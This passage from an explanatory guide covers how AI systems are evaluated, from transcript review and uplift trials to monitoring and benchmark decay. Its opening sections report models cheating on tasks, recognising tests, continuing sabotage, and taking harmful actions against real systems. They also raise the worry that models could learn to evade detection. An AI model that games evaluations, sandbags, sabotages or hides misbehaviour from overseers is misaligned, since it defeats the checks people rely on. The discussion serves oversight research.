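METR could produce three estimates only because it had looked at how Sol got its answers. The International Network advises evaluators to keep full records of the model's inputs, outputs and actions, and to read them, especially those from failed or odd runs. A low average could mean that the model lacks the skill, misread the instructions, or refused without saying so.

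Evaluators can't read thousands of long transcripts, so they also use keyword searches and language models to flag cheating and refusals. People still need to check a sample of the flags, and they should also check some unflagged transcripts to find out what the software misses. OpenAI reports that human review of an earlier model, GPT-5.4, reduced METR's estimate of its time horizon from 13 hours to 6 because some apparent successes turned out to be cheating.

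Transcripts can also show evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may change its behaviour. Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 questions in a context suggesting that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still scored 99.6% to 100%, so there was little sign that it was underperforming on purpose. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples.

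The 52% isn't a general rate, because Apollo designed the situation to give the model a reason to do badly. But it does point to a difficulty in building such tests: the details that give the model that reason may also reveal that it is being tested.

Models' ability to recognise tests is a particular problem for propensity tests, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. If a model has 1,000 chances to sabotage its developer's work and takes none of them, the 95% upper limit on its sabotage rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. But if it recognised the test in 520 cases and would have behaved well in those whatever its usual tendencies, only the other 480 are informative, and the limit rises to about 0.6%. Even this is optimistic, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

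UK AISI ran propensity tests on whether models sabotage research and found no unprompted sabotage in any model. In tests of whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI cautioned that its methods are still developing and that evaluation awareness is increasing. The 7% is probably easier to interpret than the zero, because a model behaving well only to pass the test would be expected to stop. But a model might also continue because it treats the scenario as fake and harmless.

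METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it. If future models misbehave much less often in tests, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. To tell whether a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a normal pre-release test doesn't provide.

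In 2026, UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that agents under test had taken harmful actions against real outside systems. Evaluators now need to check that the test environment is isolated as carefully as they check the scoring. Cutting off internet access where a test doesn't need it also stops a model from looking up the answers.

### Recording enough to repeat the test

The documentation stage largely determines reproducibility, which Paskov and colleagues define as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, code, methods and conditions. The Network recommends recording the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and every setting, and labelling each run as a trial, a tuning run or a final run. Without those labels, an outsider can't tell whether a team reported its only final run or the best of several.

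A report also needs to state whom the test is meant to represent. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes typical users from specialists and malicious users. A test with default settings and one attempt may represent a typical user well but a skilled attacker badly. OpenAI also lists the budget among the things to report, including the expected cost per success where applicable. If a run costs $1,000 and succeeds 30% of the time, each success costs about $3,300 on average, which may be cheap for a criminal group attacking a large company.

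Full disclosure isn't always possible, because developers could train on published tasks and some tasks contain dangerous information. Where reproducibility matters, Paskov and colleagues suggest releasing data and code securely, so that a second team can check the work without the material becoming public. They also want tests to be portable, so that another organisation can run them on its own computers with little extra engineering. UK AISI's Inspect, a free software package for running tests, already helps with this. But even with a complete record of a test, another team can't repeat it if the developer has withdrawn the model version or changed it without saying so.

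A report should also disclose what influence the developer had over it. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions or tone, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. It warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

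## Testing with people and following systems in use

A model can answer a question correctly and still not help the person who asked. That person has to know what to ask, notice wrong answers, and act on correct ones. Suppose a novice in a laboratory asks a useful question 60% of the time, the model answers 90% of those correctly, and the novice successfully carries out 40% of the correct answers. The model then helps about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4). A perfect model would help only 24% of the time, although its benchmark score would be ten points higher.

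The sum could also be wrong in the other direction, because real people ask again, look things up and learn. So evaluators who want to know what people achieve with a model have to test people, usually with an uplift study.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work involved in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

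Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals and an inventory that included materials they didn't need, but no instructions. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling two rings of DNA, and using cells to produce a virus that biologists use to carry genes. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

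Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it by about three-quarters.

The trial was too small for such a hard task. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the internet group's rate was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise completion to about 12%. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance would have required more than 300 people in each group.

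On one of the separate tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was significant among people who attended nearly every session (51 of 64 compared with 40 of 64), but leaving out the others weakens the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the trial's five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more useful for suggesting what to test next than for settling the question. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but these steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step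 has also passed the earlier ones.

The participants' records help explain the modest benefit. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and beginners would have had trouble noticing the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

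Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold. AI made no clear difference on one long-form virology test. The two studies used different tasks, so the difference between hands-on and computer work may explain only part of the contrast.

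Neither result is a good estimate of the worst case. Hong and colleagues turned off the models' safety classifiers, which would tend to make the models more helpful, but they studied beginners working alone. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

### Results that arrive late

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days later. In most sessions, participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was available only for about the last 12 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. If abilities doubled every 89 days, as METR estimated for software tasks, they would have grown about fourfold between the end of the trial and the paper's date. Skill in biology may grow at a different rate, but readers can't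 rely on the trial for reassurance about the models in use when they read the paper.

There are several ways to get an answer sooner, each with a cost:

| Change to the trial | Why it saves time | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Use on-screen tasks | Nobody has to wait for cells to grow | The trial leaves out manual skill |
| Score each step as well as completion | People who don't finish still provide evidence | Getting further may not lead to finishing |
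| Add new models during the trial | The results cover more recent models | Researchers can't easily separate the models' effects |
| Keep a laboratory and protocol ready | The next trial can start when a new model appears | Someone must pay for staff and space between trials |
| Examine the results as they arrive | Researchers can stop early if the effect is large | Five looks at the usual 5% threshold raise the risk of a false alarm to about 14% |
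| Start before the model's release | The results may be ready in time for the decision | The developer gains influence over access and publication |

Scoring each step and keeping a protocol ready seem to offer the most benefit for the effort, because they preserve the hands-on work that made the trial worth running. Researchers who analyze the data repeatedly can correct for this by setting a stricter significance threshold for each analysis. A larger pilot would also have helped, since it might have shown how rarely beginners finish.

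### Persuasion measured in donations

Persuasion trials can be larger and faster because conversations take minutes. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people, who exchanged messages with either an AI or a human without being told which. They finished the main experiments on 13 May 2026 and released the paper in June.

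In three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a conversation, and rated it again. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Several groups knew the topics in advance, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. AI still changed people's views more than any group did, beating the debaters by 4.6 points.

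Earlier research had found that changes in ratings can be unrelated to changes in behaviour, so the fourth experiment measured what people did with money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity, or to an AI about a neutral subject.

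Compared with the neutral conversation, the persuasive AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. The 14.7 pence gap (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1) is more certain than that ratio, because the fundraisers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If their effect were near the top of that range and the gap stayed the same, the AI would have been only a little over twice as effective.

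The researchers also tested whether the AI's lead came from its longer, faster replies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers slowed the AI and shortened its replies to match, its lead over debaters who had since practised against it disappeared. More factual claims were associated with more persuasion, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. An evaluator could use these findings to choose which settings to test, since limiting message length might reduce the risk more than filtering out aggressive language.

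The team contacted participants again in September. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new donation choice. A trial that ended on the first day could not have measured how quickly the effect fades. Repeated conversations might make it last longer.

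The experiment also suited the AI in some ways. Fundraisers had to type to strangers, could not paste in prepared text, and could not write while waiting for a reply. The result doesn't show that an AI would beat them at doorstep fundraising or persuade someone to give £500.

### More code, but few more releases

Experiments can randomly assign people to use AI, but they usually last only days or weeks. Records from ordinary work cover more people for longer. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools.

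Across three generations of tools, AI increased commits (the bundles of changes that programmers save) by up to 180%. Lines of code rose more than 17-fold, the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software rose by 30%. An evaluator who counted only lines of code would therefore conclude that AI had transformed productivity, even though the gain in releases was useful but much smaller.

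The 180% and 30% figures don't cover quite the same tools. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* explains that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these can't release software directly. Without these agents, the increase in commits is about 140%, still far above 30%.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, decide whether it is any good and prepare it for release. They model each stage as a combination of AI-assisted work from the previous stage and human effort. Their estimates imply that one is a poor substitute for the other. If the two have equal weight, an assumption made here for simplicity, the formula becomes:

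output = [½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

A is the work arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by 26%. To raise the stage's output further, a company would have to speed up the human part or give some of it to AI.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. New products had become more common, but their total use in the first three months after launch had not risen in any of the marketplaces. The researchers can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which may be where much of the benefit goes.

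Some evidence suggests that even activity doesn't always increase. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that average monthly commits per project fell from 19.2 to 7.7 after projects adopted AI agents. After accounting for earlier trends, it found no reliable jump at adoption and no significant decline afterwards. Demirer and colleagues counted commits per developer, so both results could be true if programmers did more work but spread it over many more projects. Neither study assigned the tools at random, so developers may have adopted them just as their work was changing for other reasons.

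### Field tests

A hospital can start testing an AI system for summarising patients' notes without putting anyone at risk by running a shadow study. The system writes its summaries alongside the normal work, and doctors assess them without acting on them. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) recommend such studies, together with measures that matter in the setting, such as whether patients have to return to hospital.

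Doctors don't rely on the summaries during shadowing, by design, but a field test can show what happens when they do. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a field test in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system in a partly controlled environment over days or weeks. Evaluators randomly assign people to versions of the system and, where they can, keep them from knowing which version they have. They combine the system's logs with surveys, and mark up the conversations to record what happened as well as whether the answers were right.

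Repeated sessions matter because people change how they use a system over time. A doctor may check every AI-written summary in the first week and hardly any by the sixth, so a one-day test would miss the errors that go unnoticed later. A large group of testers also makes it harder for a model to do well by memorising questions, since nobody can predict everything the testers will type.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested AI applications with people in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes pairing people with applications in scenarios that NIST designs around particular risks. In the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, five organisations submitted seven applications, and NIST used three scenarios, called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. Each scenario had three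 levels of testing: model testing, red-teaming and field testing. The evaluators annotated the conversations and gave the testers questionnaires.

One advantage of combining the levels is that if red-teamers can make a meal planner recommend a dangerous diet, field testers can find out how often ordinary users get the same advice. NIST combined the different kinds of evidence in "measurement trees", which show how the separate findings feed into an overall assessment. In the pilot report, NIST (2025) writes that this technique "holds great promise for future AI evaluations". However, NIST is judging its own method, and a pilot with seven applications is better evidence that the procedure can work than of how safe AI products are. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, which should make the method easier for others to try.

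Field tests are slow and expensive, as Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge, and evaluators need ethical approval and somewhere to run them. Even a field test with thousands of people can't directly measure the effect on employment or democracy. Schwartz was also the first author of ARIA's pilot plan, so *Reality Check* isn't an independent endorsement of the programme.

### Monitoring after release

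Hackenburg and colleagues found in experiments that AI can out-persuade professionals, but only observation of systems in use can show how many political campaigns use it for persuasion. The developer of Wren, the imaginary general-purpose model from the testing schedule, could start by finding out how its customers use the model.

Staff can't read millions of private conversations, and most customers wouldn't want them to. A privacy-preserving analysis gives most of the reading to software:

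1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions, such as requests for help with a complaint to a landlord.
3. The software discards any group with fewer than a set number of different users, say 1,000.
4. Analysts see only each group's label, its size and how it changes.

This would show whether many people had begun to use Wren for medical advice, which might justify a field test with physicians. But discarding small groups hides rare and dangerous uses, so the developer needs a separate detector for those. Suppose customers have 10 million conversations a week, and 100 of them involve planning a cyberattack. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 innocent conversations. If staff read every flagged conversation,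 they would intrude on thousands of innocent customers each week. A second automated check could reduce that number, but it would also miss some attacks.

Logs also cover only what happens inside the product. They could record a programmer accepting Wren's code, but not whether anybody used the resulting app. The developer therefore needs reports from outside. An incident report describes something that has happened, such as Wren deleting a customer's files. A flaw report describes a weakness that could cause harm, such as a prompt that makes Wren reveal another customer's data. Flaw reports are especially valuable because they can arrive before anyone gets hurt, but researchers may not send them if they fear a lawsuit or expect no reply.

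A good report includes the model version, the date, which tools were switched on, the steps that led to the problem and how often those steps produce it. Staff then try to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, and tell the people it affects. If other companies' models probably have the same weakness, staff should warn those companies too. After fixing the problem, they can add a check for it to the tests that future versions must pass.

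The number of reports is a poor measure of safety on its own. If reports rise from 20 a month to 60 while users grow from one million to four million, the monthly rate has fallen from 20 per million users to 15. The number of reports may also rise because the company has made its reporting form easier to find.

Reports are much less useful if they arrive late. In a 2026 case involving OpenAI, a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the government received a report on 10 September, 84 days after the event. At least six weeks passed before OpenAI knew, and at least ten more days passed before the government received the report. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay but would have done little about the second, which depended on how quickly the company decided to tell the government.

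The developer should also rerun its tests after each update, using the same harness. Jabbour and colleagues recommend testing deployed systems on new benchmarks as well. Businesses that build on Wren need notice of updates, and can keep a few hundred of their own typical tasks to rerun after each one.

None of this protects anyone unless somebody acts on it. Wren's developer could decide in advance what would count as a reason to act:

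| Signal | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in a weekly test of 500 dangerous requests | The rate falls three points below that of the release version | Restore the earlier version and investigate |
| Unauthorised access to an outside system | One confirmed case | Cut off the tool involved and notify the system's owner and the authorities within a day |
| Medical questions | They exceed 1% of conversations | Arrange a field test with physicians |
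| A serious flaw report | Staff reproduce it once | Restrict the feature until they have fixed it |

These numbers are illustrations, but each should account for the noise in its signal. If Wren refused 98% of requests at release, a drop of three points would be more than three times the standard error of the difference, so false alarms would be rare. The table should also name a person who can take each action without waiting for a meeting, because switching off a popular feature costs money and colleagues will have reasons to delay.

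### Systems that learn in use

Everything so far assumes that a model stays the same between updates. Developers usually freeze a model's weights after training, then test and release it, so customers use the version that evaluators tested. This is true even of a chatbot that remembers a customer's name, because it looks up the name without changing its weights.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if a model's weights changed with use. Its example is a coding assistant that learns whenever a programmer accepts or corrects its suggestions. This would be attractive because the assistant could pick up a team's habits and learn about new software. But it might also learn about hacking from security researchers with honest reasons to discuss it. And if people who object to a refusal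 usually have a legitimate purpose, the assistant could gradually learn to refuse less, even if nobody attacks it.

Small changes of this kind are easy to miss. Suppose the assistant refuses 98% of dangerous requests at release, and the rate falls by 0.2 percentage points a week. In a weekly test of 500 requests, that drop is far smaller than the random variation, so comparing each week with the last would probably miss it. After 26 weeks, the rate would be 92.8%, about four standard errors below the starting rate. The developer should therefore compare each result with the version it originally approved. With a trigger set at a drop of three percentage points, it would probably notice after about 15 weeks.

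A system that is tested continuously might learn from the tests. It could become more careful when questions look like an evaluation but stay careless with customers. The obvious precaution is to switch off learning during tests and keep the test conversations out of the training data.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several replacements for a single approval before release. Regulators could limit how far a system may drift from its tested state and require a new evaluation if it goes further. Developers could log what the system learned so investigators can trace a harmful change. They could also try to separate the parts that produce safe behaviour from the parts that learn, or let regulators monitor the system continuously. The Initiative acknowledges that none of these is fully developed.

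A limit on drift is hard to set. The distance between two sets of weights is easy to calculate, but a small change in weights can have a large effect on behaviour, as when harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. A limit on changes in test results is more meaningful, though it covers only what the tests measure. Separating the parts would help only if researchers could reliably locate safe behaviour inside a model, and according to the article, methods for tracking such structures as a model learns are immature.

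The most practical option for now may be to let a copy of the system learn while customers use a frozen version. The developer could test the copy every week, replace the frozen version if the copy passes, and keep the old version in case something goes wrong. Customers would wait a few days for improvements, and the tests would again apply to the product they use. Weekly testing would be much harder if every customer had a personal version, because a company with 10,000 customers would have 10,000 models to test.

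According to the article, learning of this kind was still some way off for the most advanced models in January 2026. Until it arrives, developers can put an expiry date on each evaluation and list the changes that would make it invalid sooner.

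## Detecting when a test has stopped being informative

An expiry date doesn't help if a test stops being informative sooner, and people often keep using such tests. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a popular test of whether models produce toxic text. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, yet researchers still used it widely after 2024.

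Five faults are worth checking for regularly:

| Fault | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The best models' scores bunch together near the top | Compare the gap between them with its standard error |
| Contamination | A model does better on published questions than on new ones of the same kind | Write new questions and compare the scores |
| Wrong answer keys | Strong models agree with one another but not with the key | Ask specialists to audit a random sample |
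| Outdated items | Newer models fail questions that older models passed | Date each item and recheck answers that can change |
| Too few hard items | The best model's score has a very wide margin of error | Count the items that the best models fail |

These signs are reasons to look more closely, but they aren't proof. For example, strong models might all disagree with a correct answer key because they learned the same mistake from the same websites.

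### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation. The best models' scores are too close to tell apart in both cases, but only saturated scores are near the highest that seems achievable.

Math-500, a set of 500 maths problems, is saturated, as its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% and have almost no room to improve. LiveBench has stagnated. Its designers regularly add new questions to avoid contamination, but the top models were still only about one point apart, at around 79%. A better kind of model might score higher, as has happened on other tests. Faulty questions may also be lowering every model's score, so the designers should check for them before concluding that models have stopped improving.

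Neither definition depends on how well people do. Models can outperform people and still differ measurably from one another. Saturation isn't always a problem. If every leading model scores near the maximum on a valid test, the models may simply have mastered the task.

To measure how closely the top scores bunch together, Akhtar and colleagues use a saturation index:

SE = √[s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m]

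R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, SE is the standard error of the gap between them, and m is the effective number of items. The index runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means the scores are harder to tell apart. The study labels values below 0.01 "very low", those from 0.01 to 0.3 "low", from 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", from 0.7 to 0.9 "high", and 0.9 or above "very high".

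The study sets m to the square root of the real number of items. This choice makes a big difference. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 92% on a test with 1,000 items:

| Items counted | m | Standard error | R | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of 1,000 (the study's choice) | 31.6 | 6.2 points | 0.48 | 0.79 | High |
| All 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 2.73 | 0.0006 | Very low |

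The same scores get nearly opposite labels. Akhtar and colleagues took the square root of the number of questions because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. That reason is practical, but it doesn't mean 1,000 questions provide only as much information as 32.

Counting every item also has a problem, because even five equally good models will score differently by chance. If their errors were independent, the best and worst would differ by 2.7 standard errors or more about 5% of the time. So the example is borderline, and calling its saturation "very low" is as misleading as calling it "high".

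The study's own sensitivity checks point the same way. Akhtar and colleagues changed one setting at a time and compared the results with those from the standard formula:

| Change | Rank correlation with the standard index | Benchmarks that keep their label |
|---|---|---|
| Use the top three models instead of five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Ignore the number of items (m = 1) | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Count every item | 0.92 | 18.3% |

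A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the benchmarks stayed in the same order. The order is fairly stable, and Akhtar and colleagues report that most benchmarks that changed label moved only to a neighbouring one. But only 11 of the 60 kept their label when every item counted. The index is therefore better for choosing which benchmarks to examine first than for concluding that any one of them is no longer informative.

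For a single benchmark, it is more useful to look at the gap in ordinary standard errors. The last column below recalculates R for the study's five worked cases with every item counted:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Study's index | R with every item counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.6 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 (very high) | 1.4 |
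| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | 8.7 |

The top models on LiveBench and Math-500 are too close to separate by either method. The two methods give different results for TruthfulQA, where the study reports early signs of convergence but a gap of 4.2 standard errors is very unlikely to be due to chance. Newer models may also have changed these results, since the Math-500 scores come from 2025 models such as o3 and Grok-4.

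### What 60 benchmarks have in common

To find out why some tests last longer than others, Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and usable leaderboards, then added some to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. Twenty-three researchers helped to record 14 properties of the final 60, which the team used to test six hypotheses:

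| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests were more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
| Human-written tests last longer than synthetic ones | All 60, by how people made them | Expert-written tests did better at similar ages, while synthetic tests were too new to judge |
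| Multiple-choice and similar tests saturate faster than open-ended ones | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests are more saturated | All 60 | Saturation rose with age, but popularity had no clear effect once age was taken into account |
| Tests built from templates saturate faster | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference |

Nearly half of the benchmarks (29 of 60) had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a combined analysis of all the properties.

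The finding about the number of items follows partly from the formula. A longer test has a smaller standard error, so it gets a lower index even if its scores are just as close together. More items help to separate models, but the study can't show how much they delay saturation.

The study found no evidence that keeping a benchmark private protects it from saturation, but with only four private benchmarks it had little chance of finding any. Even if all four had been unsaturated, a simple count would not have shown a significant difference, because that would happen by chance about one time in 15. Keeping a test private is also meant to make its answers harder for models to memorise, and it can't stop models from getting better at the subject.

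The case for expert-written questions is somewhat stronger, although the kinds of benchmark also differed in age. ARC-AGI, one of the study's examples of a test that had lasted, is now out of date as an example, because by July 2026 ARC Prize had verified a score of 97.5% on its first version. Expert questions may keep a test informative for longer, but designers still need a plan for when it stops being informative.

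### Checking for contamination

The most direct way to check for contamination is to search the training data for the test's questions. Usually only the developer can do this, and a search for the exact wording will miss a paraphrase or a translation.

Outsiders look instead for signs that a model has memorized the test. They may hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in, or check whether the model is more confident about the test's questions than about similar ones it hasn't seen. Akhtar and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of real test questions with unnaturally high accuracy.

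These methods can fail on current models. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained open models on test questions and then tested ten detection methods on them. Some worked at first, but on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, many did little better than guessing, even though the models' scores were still inflated. This is partly because the methods look for memorised questions. A contaminated model can also become more confident about similar questions it has never seen, which removes the contrast the methods rely on.

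*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same weakness when questions leak into the reinforcement learning stage. Its proposed method improves on earlier ones by up to 30% on a standard measure of detection accuracy, but a clean result from a detector is still only weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the test.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, points out that detectors find past contamination but can't guarantee that a test will stay clean. The survey recommends that auditors record what kind of leak they looked for, what access they had, how they calibrated the detector and how often it raises false alarms. They should also record how long the test had been public before the model's training data ended.

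Writing new questions is more expensive but gives a clearer answer, because it measures how much the score is inflated. If a model gets 90% on 500 published questions and 80% on 200 new ones, the gap is about 3.2 times its standard error, so it probably isn't luck.

The new questions might simply be harder, though. Evaluators can check this with an older model whose training ended before the test came out. If its score drops only from 70% to 69%, the two sets are probably about equally hard, and contamination becomes the likely explanation for the first model's drop. A drop to 60% would mean the new questions are probably harder, which may be enough to explain the first model's lower score.

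### Wrong and outdated answers

Akhtar and colleagues found documented faults, including contamination, ambiguous questions and wrong answers, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Experts rarely have time to check a whole test, but they can estimate its error rate by checking a random sample.

Suppose specialists check 200 random items from a 5,000-item test and find 12 wrong answer keys. The best estimate of the error rate is 6%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 3.5% to 10.2%, so the whole test probably has between about 170 and 510 wrong keys. Even if the specialists had found no errors, up to about 1.5% of the keys, or 75 items, could still be wrong.

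Estimating a test's overall error rate requires a random sample of its questions. Specialists who want to repair the test will find more errors per hour if they check only the questions that strong models fail, but that sample gives a poor estimate of the overall rate. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, concentrated on tasks that models often failed, so the error rate it found doesn't apply to the rest of the test.

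Wrong keys also lower the highest score that a model can honestly reach:

expected score = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)wg

Here a is the share of questions the model really answers correctly, w is the share whose answer keys are wrong, and g is the chance that a mistaken answer matches a wrong key. With w at 6%, a perfect model would score 94%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, g is about one-third if the model's mistakes are random, so a model that is right 98% of the time would score about 92%. Someone who assumed the maximum was 100% would think the model had eight points left to gain, when it had fewer than two. The faulty virology questions in MMLU lowered strong models' scores in the same way, but by much more.

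A score above the attainable maximum is suspicious too. Given the uncertainty in the audit, the maximum here is probably between 90% and 96.5%. A model that scores 98% is probably matching some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because it has seen the key or learned the same mistakes elsewhere.

An answer key can become outdated. For example, a question about which drug doctors should try first may need a new answer when the guidelines change. Until someone updates the key, a model with current knowledge will lose marks for answering correctly. Designers can limit the work by marking which answers could change and rechecking only those, perhaps once a year.

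### What averages hide

A model's average score doesn't show which test items are too easy, out of date or badly written. The position paper that described RealToxicityPrompts therefore argues that evaluators should normally release every item with each model's response, its score and the test conditions. It introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

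Two statistics are especially useful. An item's difficulty index is the average share of the available marks that models earn on it, so a higher number means an easier item. Its discrimination is the correlation between models' scores on that item and their scores on the rest of the test. If discrimination is near zero or negative, stronger models do no better on the item than weaker ones, which may mean that the answer key is wrong, the wording is ambiguous, or the item tests something the rest of the test doesn't.

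The paper applied these statistics to 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, using 72 models from after June 2024. The models averaged at least 80% of the marks on 373 items, and every model got the same score on another 22. Almost 40% of the items therefore probably did little to separate the best models. The 373 easy items still had an average discrimination of about 0.50, because weaker models failed some of them. These items could still help a company choose between small, cheap models.

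Item-level data can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. One task in bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, is meant to test deduction. It states what each kind of animal fears, then asks questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. When researchers grouped the questions by how models performed on them, the groups largely matched the answers. One group consisted entirely of the 240 questions whose answer was "sheep". Part of a model's score seems to depend on which animals it tends to name, not on how well it reasons.

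Records for each item also make close comparisons more precise. In the example with scores of 95% and 92%, the standard error of the gap was 1.1 points. Suppose the records show that the two models differed on only 50 of the 1,000 questions, with the better model right on 40 and the other right on 10. Calculating the standard error from these question-by-question differences lowers it to 0.7 points.

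These statistics need careful interpretation. Many models share training data or descend from the same earlier model, so results from 72 models are not 72 independent observations. A specialist should read an item with low discrimination before anyone deletes it. A team that automatically removed every question that strong models get wrong might lose its best questions and keep the ones that match the models' shared mistakes.

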